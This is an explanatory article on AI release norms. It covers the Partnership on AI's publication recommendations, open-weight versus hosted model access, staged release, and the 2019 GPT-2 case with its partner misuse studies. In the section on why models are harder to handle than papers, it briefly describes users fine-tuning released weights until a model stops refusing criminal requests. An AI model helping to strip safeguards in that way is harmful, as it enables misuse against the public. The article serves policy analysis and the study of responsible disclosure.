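# Release norms for AI models and the Partnership on AI's publication guidance

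## What is a release norm, and why did the question arise in AI?

A release norm is a shared expectation in a research field about what to publish, when, to whom and with what precautions. In artificial intelligence (AI), release norms became a matter of public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the full version because it feared malicious use. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, issued voluntary recommendations for research papers in 2021 and for foundation models in 2023. Foundation models learn from broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

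Researchers follow a norm by custom. A researcher who ignores one may lose the respect of colleagues, but no authority can fine or prosecute them for it, as a state can for breaking the law. A company policy is firmer than a norm but applies only within the company. Google stated in 2019 that it reviews its research for potential abuse before sharing it, but this bound only its own staff. Conference rules apply to anyone who wants to present there. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, but they could still post the same paper online without one.

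In practice these categories overlap. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accompanies a law, the AI Act, but is not binding, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Companies that sign the code still commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

### The basic terms

"Publication" has a broad meaning in this debate. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) uses it to cover peer-reviewed papers, preprints (papers posted before any review), blog posts and open-source code. Under this definition, a student who puts the code for a term project on a public website has published it.

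Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. Face filters in phone video apps, for example, often run from a copy of the weights stored on the phone.

A model has open weights if anyone can download them. A medical practice could run such a model on its own machine, so that patient records never leave the building. People often call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most of the releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

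With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests to the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. The writing assistant Grammarly corrects grammar this way. The developer can monitor requests, limit them or cut off a user's access.

Technology is dual-use if it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Film studios use software that swaps faces in video, and so do people who make fake sexual images of someone without consent. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, adds that AI is dual-use on two levels, because people can use a system directly for good or bad purposes and can also modify a system designed only for good ones. A release decision therefore has to account for how others could modify the model.

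"Downstream consequences" is the Partnership's term for the effects of research on society, usually through its applications. For example, a team that makes facial recognition more accurate may care only about its score on a standard test, but a police force may later use the method to track people across a city.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the last term, information hazard, for a risk that arises from spreading true information. A small example is telling a stranger that the neighbours are away until Sunday and keep a key under the flowerpot. Because the information is true, checking a paper for errors will not remove the hazard.

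### The custom of openness

In 2019, machine learning already had a strong release norm that favoured publishing quickly and for free. Researchers post preprints on arXiv, an open online archive, often with their code. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, give an example of how the field enforced this norm. When the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* planned to put its articles behind a paywall, researchers protested. The journal had broken no law or conference rule. Meanwhile, leading conferences were moving towards open review and asking authors for their code and data.

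*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), by the same two authors, traces the custom to a wish to spread the benefits of research and to let researchers criticise and build on one another's work. According to the Partnership on AI's page about publication norms, openness lets outside readers find mistakes that the authors missed, other groups check whether results hold, and newcomers learn the craft by repeating experiments. The public can also discuss a danger that it knows about, and other researchers can start work on countermeasures.

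Releasing a model's weights has some of the same benefits as publishing a paper. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour, and that some research into how models work internally requires direct access to the weights. People can also adapt a model to languages that its developer neglected. However, the weights alone are not enough to repeat the training, which requires the data and the training code.

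AI research was never as open as its reputation suggested. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed that few labs consistently published fully runnable systems, and that labs often left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. Their reasons were often practical or commercial. These mixed motives complicate any norm of caution, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is withholding something to prevent harm or to protect its intellectual property. The Partnership on AI acknowledged this difficulty in 2021 and did not claim to have solved it.

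### Why a model is harder to handle than a paper

In most branches of engineering, it takes a lot of work to turn a published result into something anyone can use. In aviation, that work is governed by safety standards, methods of risk analysis and rules on who is responsible for a failure. In AI, there can be very little work left to do after publication. The same company may do the research, train the model and sell the product, and the Partnership on AI found that often no clear line separates disseminating research from deploying a product. Uploading a model with a paper does both at once. A few researchers facing a conference deadline may then decide whether to release the model, without the checks that would precede a product launch in other fields.

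A model is also much easier to use than a paper. Someone who wants to apply a new method from a paper has to understand it and build a working version, whereas the weights of a language model are already a working version. Shevlane describes a model as both information and a tool, because people can inspect and copy the file, but on the right computer they can also use it to write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning without knowing how it does so.

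This dual character weakens the precaution of publishing some details and concealing the rest. That method works for facts, as when a hospital reveals how many patients it treated but keeps their names private. Shevlane argues that practical knowledge can't be divided this way, because users know either too little to operate the technology at all or enough to do harm with it as well. Hosted access offers a way around this problem by letting people use the tool without obtaining the information they would need to rebuild it.

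A developer also cannot recall a model once others have copied it. The same is true of a published paper, but a copied model keeps its full capability, and whoever has the copy can change it. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a crime and then releases the weights. A user can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small set of new examples, until it no longer refuses, and can then share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. If the developer later finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, it protects only the people who install it. The developer cannot see who is still using the old version or what they are using it for.

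A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. That gives some reason to wait when the dangers are unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists hosted access and staged release among the ways to keep more remedies available. But delay disadvantages the researchers and small firms that go without the model, so irreversibility alone does not settle how long to wait. It also does not make every release dangerous. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse from the largest open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because these models need so much computing power and expertise.

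Even a laboratory that weighs all this carefully can fail if it acts alone. The Partnership on AI describes several hypothetical cases. One organisation delays a system to work on protections, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. A team withholds its training data as too risky, and a conference rejects the paper because its rules require open data. A third group publishes only the parts it considers safe, and a student reconstructs the rest from them. These cases show how separate decisions might conflict, but not how often they do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found no common standards in general use for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

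### The Partnership on AI

According to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers from six technology companies founded the Partnership in late 2016: Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Its anniversary history, *Progress Through Partnership*, omits Apple and counts five founders. Six directors from non-profit organisations joined the board in 2017.

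The bylaws still require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, according to the organisation's page on *Transparency and Governance*. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new members, called partners, but it does not decide what individual projects conclude. Companies that join make a yearly charitable contribution, and they may not earmark their main funding for a particular programme. Corporate money made up 53% of revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The rules make it difficult for a donor to buy a particular recommendation, but the organisation still depends on corporate money, some of which comes from developers whose releases its guidance concerns.

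The Partnership writes guidance by consultation. *How ABOUT ML Taps Collective Wisdom* (Yang, 2019) describes the procedure for a project on documenting machine-learning systems. Staff publish a draft, anyone may comment, an expert committee advises on revisions, and the organisers seek out communities that technology policy tends to overlook. The Partnership hopes enough organisations will adopt the resulting practices to make them industry norms. For the 2021 recommendations, the Partnership held two years of meetings and workshops and studied how biosecurity and cybersecurity handle dangerous findings.

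The Partnership on AI's guidance is voluntary. People from many partner organisations contributed to the 2021 document, but the Partnership cautioned against reading it as the view of any particular member. According to the Partnership's own history, Meta cited the publication norms when it released the language model OPT-175B in 2022. The citation shows that Meta knew of the guidance, but not that the guidance changed how Meta released the model.

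The organisation has grown since then. *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI* (2019) reported 100 partners in 12 countries in September 2019, and *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), which the organisation published in July 2026, reported more than 150 in over 20 countries. The partner list in its March 2026 annual report includes OpenAI, all the founding companies, the BBC, the American Civil Liberties Union and UNICEF, but not Anthropic, one of the leading developers, or Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The Partnership on AI announced six more partners in September 2026 and eight in October. Its website then listed AI safety, labour, public policy and human connection among its research areas, but none devoted to publication.

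### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- **2020:** OpenAI offers its successor, GPT-3, through hosted access.
- **2020:** NeurIPS requires authors to write a broader impact statement.
- **March 2021:** NeurIPS introduces a checklist for papers at that year's conference.
- **May 2021:** The Partnership on AI publishes its recommendations for research papers.
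- **2022:** Meta releases OPT-175B and cites the Partnership's publication norms.
- **2023:** The Partnership publishes its guidance for foundation models.
- **2025:** The European Commission approves the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **July 2026:** The Partnership announces a public tracker and a yearly report on progress in responsible AI.
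- **November 2026:** Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, publish a risk framework for open-weight models.

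## How can a model be released in part, and what did GPT-2's staged release show?

A developer who fears misuse can restrict a release without keeping everything secret. The Partnership on AI describes four choices: when to release the work, to whom, which components to include and on what terms. It expects most release plans to combine them. The aim is to make misuse slower and less convenient, so that people with little money or skill give up and everyone else has time to prepare. The Partnership does not promise that these measures will prevent harmful use permanently.

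### Timing

In a delayed release, the developer waits until it is satisfied that protections are in place, which can take indefinitely long. In a timed release, the developer announces the date in advance, which commits it to releasing the model after a period of preparation, though the protections may not be ready by then. A developer that does not want to commit so early can instead announce a date for re-evaluating the decision.

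An event-triggered release depends on something outside the laboratory. For example, the developer may publish once another group is close to releasing similar work, because secrecy then offers little protection. But the developer may struggle to find out what the other group is doing, because AI laboratories often keep unfinished work private.

In a staged release, the developer starts with weaker versions of a model and observes how people use them before it releases stronger ones. The evidence this produces can mislead. If nobody uses a small model to write spam, the reason may only be that it writes badly.

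None of these options prevents misuse after the final release. Their value depends on what people do with the extra time, such as whether a social media company builds a filter. It also depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding delays only those who cannot get a comparable capability another way.

### Audience

A developer can share work with a few people before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. Trusted academics and other experts can look for dangers and work on protections. The Partnership also mentions journalists, who may report a risky finding more carefully if they have had time to understand it. Under an ask-for-access policy, anyone can apply and the developer decides case by case.

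Checking every applicant for every model takes a lot of work. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, by Ovadya and Whittlestone, proposes safety levels for recipients, so that an organisation could pass one audit and then obtain all material at its level. At the time, researchers were vetting applicants with improvised web searches.

Restricting the audience keeps out casual misusers but does less to stop someone willing to lie on an application. The developer also cannot control what recipients do with a file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that recipients may share a password or send the weights to a friend. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

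### Components

An AI project produces findings, data, a model, code and sometimes an interface, and the developer can decide separately how much of each to release. It can describe a finding in detail or only in outline. It can withhold the training data, which makes it harder to build a rival model, but publish a small sample so that others can still check the results. It can release a smaller model than the one it trained. It can release code that trains a model on a single graphics processor, which is less useful to a malicious group than code that runs on hundreds. If the main purpose is to provide a useful application, releasing only an interface may be enough.

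Which component to withhold depends on who might cause harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three kinds of hazard. A product hazard is finished software that people can misuse without technical skill. A data hazard is material such as weights or code that someone with some skill could turn into a harmful tool. An attention hazard is an idea that malicious people may not have had yet, such as using a cloned voice for telephone fraud. Precautions against one hazard can make another worse. A public warning about cloned voices may persuade telephone companies to build defences, but it can also give fraudsters the idea.

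When Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT, they withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. According to Shevlane, this did not solve the problem. Users who found a substitute for the missing code had the complete chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all. The precaution may have favoured persistent users, who were not necessarily well-intentioned.

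Even a careful choice of which components to release can fail to prevent misuse because of what others publish. Two pieces of research that look harmless separately may enable serious misuse together, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the composition problem. They also describe a "slow drip" problem, in which a field advances in such small steps that no single paper seems dangerous enough to withhold.

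### Terms of use

Developers can attach conditions to a release through a licence, a memorandum of understanding or a contract. Under the Partnership's sample clauses, recipients may not share the material without permission, must protect it from public access and may use it only for specified purposes. They are also asked to consult the original team before using it in a new way.

Licences that restrict use work best on people who have something to lose. A large company will probably not build a product around a forbidden use, because the developer could sue. The Partnership concedes that such terms may not deter malicious actors and lists enforcement among the practical difficulties. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so it offers little help against a stranger who finds a leaked copy. The same terms have more force under hosted access, because the developer can monitor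 use and close an account.

### Structured access

The Partnership lists four choices but does not say how much control each leaves with the developer. Shevlane starts from that question and proposes structured access, in which people can use a model but cannot change or rebuild it.

Releasing a model in part requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what purpose. For example, the developer can vet users or train the model to refuse certain requests. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around these limits by altering the model or building their own copy.

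Shevlane's main example is GPT-3. OpenAI considered some uses of the model generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as social media posts, case by case. It could also change these rules later.

Hosted access still leaks some information. Users can train an imitation on a model's answers, so developers may limit the number of requests. Solaiman reports that a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI could work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

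Hosting also makes independent research harder. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. A shared organisation could host models for small laboratories that cannot afford to do so themselves. Some systems, such as those in self-driving cars, have to run on the user's own hardware because they may lose their internet connection. Engineers have experimented with protections for these cases. One method makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it, and another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane considers these protections less secure than keeping the model on a server.

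One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that open weights do not make a model's governance democratic, because they let everyone use the model but give no one a say in how others use it. Shevlane adds that wide availability may benefit those who are already powerful. For example, employers can use AI surveillance software on their staff far more easily than staff can use it on them. These are good reasons to doubt that openness equalises power, but they do not show that companies will use their control well. Shevlane therefore wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for access.

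### The gradient of release

Solaiman arranges release methods on a six-level gradient, based on generative AI systems from 2018 to 2022. She separates hosted access through a simple page or chat window from hosted access through an API, which lets programmers do more with the model.

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to show | Google's Imagen |
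| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface for requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

More open releases let outsiders examine a system more thoroughly but make it harder for the developer to control the risks. The order of the levels is not entirely consistent, because staged release describes a schedule and the other levels describe a degree of access. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and is now downloadable, so Solaiman classifies each system by its original release.

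She found that developers became more closed after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (another word for weights) mostly stayed near the open end, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. This could reflect caution or commercial interest. OpenAI did not announce another open language model until 2025, when its chief operating officer called the planned model "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

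### A disclosure ladder for safety research

AI safety research poses a special problem for disclosure, because the evidence that a model is safe may include the attacks that defeat it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for such work. At level 0, researchers publish everything the law permits. At level 1, they publish the work but remove dangerous details, such as weights or descriptions of attacks. At level 2, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who try to replicate the results or break the system. At level 3, they announce what they are withholding and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

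Navaie compares this with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret. In the same way, a laboratory could show the evidence for a safety claim without giving away a dangerous capability.

The proposal also specifies who decides on restrictions, which the Partnership's list of options leaves open. A committee with at least one outside expert would have to record who might misuse the material, how much harm is plausible, whether milder precautions would suffice, which restriction level applies and when to reconsider. Any omission would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee with at least half new members. For companies, Navaie allows the internal safety team to replace the outside expert in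 some cases, which weakens the check where commercial motives are strongest. In an audit of eight papers, raters applied the proposal's scoring rubric fairly consistently, but the audit did not test whether the restriction levels reduce misuse.

### Protecting credit with a hash

Researchers who delay a paper may lose the credit for it if someone else publishes first. To avoid this, they can deposit the paper with a trusted party, such as a journal, that can confirm the date. The Partnership also suggests publishing the paper's cryptographic hash, which doesn't require showing the paper to anyone.

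A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins with 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, but it is practically impossible to work back from the hash to an unknown paper or to find a second file with the same hash.

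Call the paper *p* and the hash function *H*. The method then has four steps:

1. The author computes the hash, *h* = *H*(*p*).
2. The author posts *h* under their own name on a site that records the date, and keeps *p* secret.
3. When it is safe to do so, the author publishes *p*.
4. Anyone can compute *H*(*p*) and check that it equals *h*.

If the two hashes match, the author had this exact file when the first hash was posted. The author reveals the paper itself at the end, not a "key" as the Partnership writes, because a hash has no key. The author must keep the original file, because changing even one comma would produce a different hash. If the secret is only one sentence, a rival could hash likely sentences until one matches, so the author should add a long random string before hashing and reveal it later.

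A match does not prove that the paper is correct, that the person who posted the hash did the work, or that nobody else made the discovery earlier. Someone could hash a stolen manuscript, or post hashes of ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. The date is only as reliable as the site that recorded it, and the hash does not show whether the delay was justified.

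A hash also does little for a young researcher who needs publications to get a job. The Partnership therefore sketches a procedure for conferences and journals. Authors tell the reviewers that they may want to delay publication. If the paper is accepted, they can ask the organisers to publish it later, and can withdraw it if the organisers refuse. They keep a log of accepted but unpublished papers to show to employers. This would work only if conferences and employers recognised such papers, so it would need a new release norm.

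### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known test of staged release. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* studied it as one of several cases in which AI researchers tried new ways of sharing their work. The model learned to predict the next word by training on the text of eight million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage a user gave it. OpenAI introduced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* and published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

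OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It also reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it expected the decision to limit their number at first and give the field time for a discussion.

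In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. GPT-2's release was therefore not a test of a schedule fixed in advance.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
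| August | 774 million | First report on the release and a model agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI initially reported that the three smaller versions of GPT-2 had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. It released the last weights on 5 November, 264 days after announcing the model.

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how much demand there was for good uses and how soon others might publish similar models. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version, and so judged that releasing it would add little risk.

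Four universities and institutes studied the larger models before their public release. OpenAI's standard agreement allowed partners to use the model only for internal, non-commercial research, and required an update every four weeks. Partners had to submit their manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but it would decide what those were. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access to the model over an unflattering result.

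### What the partner studies found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the results of GPT-2's staged release. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely evaluating its own decision.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first experiments, a person picked the best samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found these stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

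A second experiment removed the human selection. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it to be with more readers.

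OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to release the full model. The argument is reasonable because the 774-million model was already public, but every step may look small if a developer compares each version only with the previous one. The score rose by 0.84 points between the 355-million model and the full model, which was a significant difference. The experiment also used a single news topic and did not measure how much a better model would help a large disinformation campaign.

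The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. It generated about 50 samples from each of the four models and found that the models quickly picked up the vocabulary and most of the positions of their sources, though some samples contradicted themselves. The study showed that extremists could produce propaganda this way, but not that any had done so.

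Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury researchers tried a detector built on GROVER, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It missed most of the fine-tuned texts but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers thought this could still be useful, because even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be grounds to suspect an account.

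OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would need 99.9% or more. If 1 post in 100 on a website is synthetic and the detector misclassifies 5% of posts of either kind, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 that people had written. About five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI concluded that platforms should also look at other signals, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

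The other two partners, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied bias and the detection of fine-tuned models. The report describes their projects but gives few results.

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had written code for it. Most of these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had apparently created a minor attention hazard. They admitted that forums reveal little about governments and organised criminals.

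### Replications

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that replication was feasible. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

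A comparable model was therefore available for more than two months before OpenAI released its own. By November, others had released even larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it was completing the stages mainly to give the field a full test case. Any protection the staged release provided must have come almost entirely from its first six months.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's developers at first withheld its largest versions, Hugging Face chose not to release some of its models, and AI21 Labs published only a version about as large as the GPT-2 models already public. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Leahy's change of mind supports that view, but the Brown release shows its limits, since only one group was needed to make a substitute public.

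Solaiman and colleagues drew three recommendations from the staged release. First, AI researchers should develop better methods for weighing benefits against risks before publication, because OpenAI had found this difficult. Second, they should make it easier to share models with outside testers, for example by vetting a tester once for several models. Third, laboratories should talk to one another before they publish. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether or how soon others would release something similar, although its strategy depended on that.

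### The critics and OpenAI's replies

MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the February decision a smart precaution and others considered it a publicity stunt. A commentary on Zeus News mocked the "puffy press release", which included an animation of dancing text. OpenAI maintained that it was conducting an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. Both views of the decision could be right, since a sincere precaution can also be good publicity. OpenAI did publish the model's failures along with its successes, and it followed up with nine months of research. But its monitoring suggests that the publicity drew malicious users' attention to a tool that few of them knew how to use.

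The second charge was that OpenAI had harmed open science. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that the decision "rankled many in the AI community", because nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details. The Brown students showed that replication was possible, though they had to spend time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the full model, because its author thought that side of the debate had received little careful attention. The author did not claim to know which decision was right.

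The GROVER team argued that defenders needed access to powerful generators because, in its tests, the best detector of machine-written news was the model that had written it. OpenAI replied that release also helps attackers and that detectors can fail. It also had evidence against the GROVER team's premise, since its own best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, and worked better than a detector of the same size made from GPT-2. But OpenAI had trained that detector on GPT-2's output, so defenders still needed at least samples from the model. OpenAI had published such samples in May without releasing the larger weights.

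OpenAI also had defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider misuse before each release. The dispute continued in March 2025, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of "rewriting" the history of the launch in its new post about safety, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

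### The missing comparison

Nobody can say how much misuse the staged release prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full weights in February 2019. The lack of visible misuse has several possible explanations: the delay may have given people time to prepare, skilled groups may have used the model where OpenAI could not see them, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. The last explanation would fit OpenAI's expectation that misuse would become more likely as such models improved.

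The Brown students' model is the closest available comparison to the staged release, because they published it all at once. OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. This somewhat supports the view that the model's weakness mattered more than the release schedule, but two months of watching public forums is a short and narrow test. Counts of machine-written spam or propaganda on large platforms, before and after each release, would have been more informative. But they would have required separating GPT-2's output from that of its substitutes, which the detectors of 2019 could not do reliably.

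It is equally unclear whether GPT-2's staged release influenced other laboratories. Hugging Face and the GROVER team may have been cautious because of OpenAI's example, or because they had the same worries. The result also does not carry over easily to stronger models. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI controlled only the size of the model that people could download. A smaller model is worse at both harmful and useful tasks, and anyone who downloaded it could fine-tune it as they liked.

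## What did the Partnership on AI recommend for publishing research?

*Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper the Partnership on AI published on 6 May 2021, contains six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research group leaders, and conferences and journals. Most of them ask people to discuss the possible effects of research earlier and more openly. Only the sixth deals with papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full, and the Partnership first looks for a safer way to publish them.

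### How the Partnership wrote it

By 2019, OpenAI had co-hosted a discussion on publication norms with the Partnership and shared what it had learned from releasing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues reported that several partner organisations, which they did not name, were already trying out processes based on the project. In a 2020 job notice, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the Partnership wrote that the two main obstacles to more responsible publication were laboratories' difficulty coordinating and their lack of practical resources.

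Participants in the Partnership's meetings disagreed widely. Some researchers thought their job was to advance science and that the consequences were not their concern. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do about it. Even people who agreed that AI should benefit society disagreed about how to weigh open inquiry against possible harm. The Partnership decided to issue advice without waiting for a consensus because the research was moving fast.

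The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit research group, made a written submission after co-hosting two public consultations with the Partnership on 13 and 20 May 2020. Its *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* makes six proposals:

1. Create tools for difficult publication decisions, such as panels of outside experts, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
2. Allow extra pages for negative results.
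3. Build a network of peers who assess new models while imagining themselves in other people's social positions, an exercise based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance".
4. Require a statement of broader impact at every conference, as NeurIPS did in 2020.
5. Have researchers publish the results and social effects they expect before they start a project.
6. Make the requirements for publication stricter for riskier papers.

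For the last proposal, the institute sketched a scoring method. Each type of risk has a weight, *w*, for how bad its consequences would be. A reviewer gives each risk a likelihood score, *s*, from 0 to 5, and adds up the products:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The conference then averages the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold, the conference can reject the paper, consult outside experts or set stricter conditions. For example, suppose fake sexual images have a weight of 5 and forged political speeches a weight of 3. A reviewer who scores their likelihood at 4 and 2 gets a total of 26, and one who scores them at 3 and 1 gets 18. The paper's average is 22.

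The institute proposed no weights or threshold, and the outcome would depend heavily on both. Adding the products also means that many remote risks can outweigh a serious one. Ten risks, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 1, total 20, while a single risk with a weight of 5 and a likelihood of 3 totals 15. The Partnership's white paper has no numerical scores, but it likewise recommends closer review for riskier work.

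The institute also worried that strict norms could shut out newcomers from countries where AI research is young, or give companies an excuse to suppress findings that hurt them. Rejected work might move to a "black market" where no expert criticises it. The institute thought this unlikely because AI researchers need recognised publications for their careers, although the two Brown University students who copied GPT-2 attracted attention just by releasing their copy. To prevent unfair suppression, the institute suggested a public list of rejected papers with the reasons, and a right of appeal. But because many authors post preprints, the list could help malicious readers find papers rejected as dangerous.

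In December 2020, the Partnership co-hosted a day-long workshop at NeurIPS called *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. Its organisers, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), cited concerns about harmful research, including papers published at NeurIPS. According to the Partnership's account, social media had not always been a productive place to argue about impact statements. The organisers accepted 15 papers but gave most of the day to panels, whose members included AI researchers, a philosopher, a research funder and an editor from *Nature*.

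### Scope and authority

The white paper covers accidents, misuse and other harm to society from the use of research. It mostly leaves aside research integrity, which concerns honest and repeatable results, and research ethics, which concerns the treatment of participants and their data. A team could get consent from everyone in its training videos, report its results accurately and still publish a tool for making fake sexual images.

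The Partnership addressed its recommendations mainly to researchers, their leaders and publishers because they are closest to peer review and had been the most active in its meetings. It gave little advice to funders, regulators and product managers, but hoped to include more groups in later versions.

Rosie Campbell of the Partnership on AI led the writing. People from Google, the software company ServiceNow and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, among others, contributed significantly. The Partnership did not claim to speak for its members or for the contributors' employers, so the mention of Google in the acknowledgements doesn't commit Google to following the advice.

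The Partnership bases all six recommendations on the premise that researchers share responsibility for what others do with their work. It argues that researchers have moral obligations like everyone else, know the technology best, and receive funding because people expect their work to have an impact. But it concedes that predicting indirect effects takes expertise from many fields, so it asks researchers to contribute what they know and expects leaders, publishers and outside experts to do the rest.

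### Advice for researchers

Suppose a university team has found a way to swap faces in video using a single photograph of a person, instead of the hundreds that earlier methods needed.

The Partnership first recommends that researchers report what their work contributes, why they did it, what consequences it could have, and how much computing power it used. It wants them to do this even when nobody requires it, including in preprints and blog posts that no reviewer will see.

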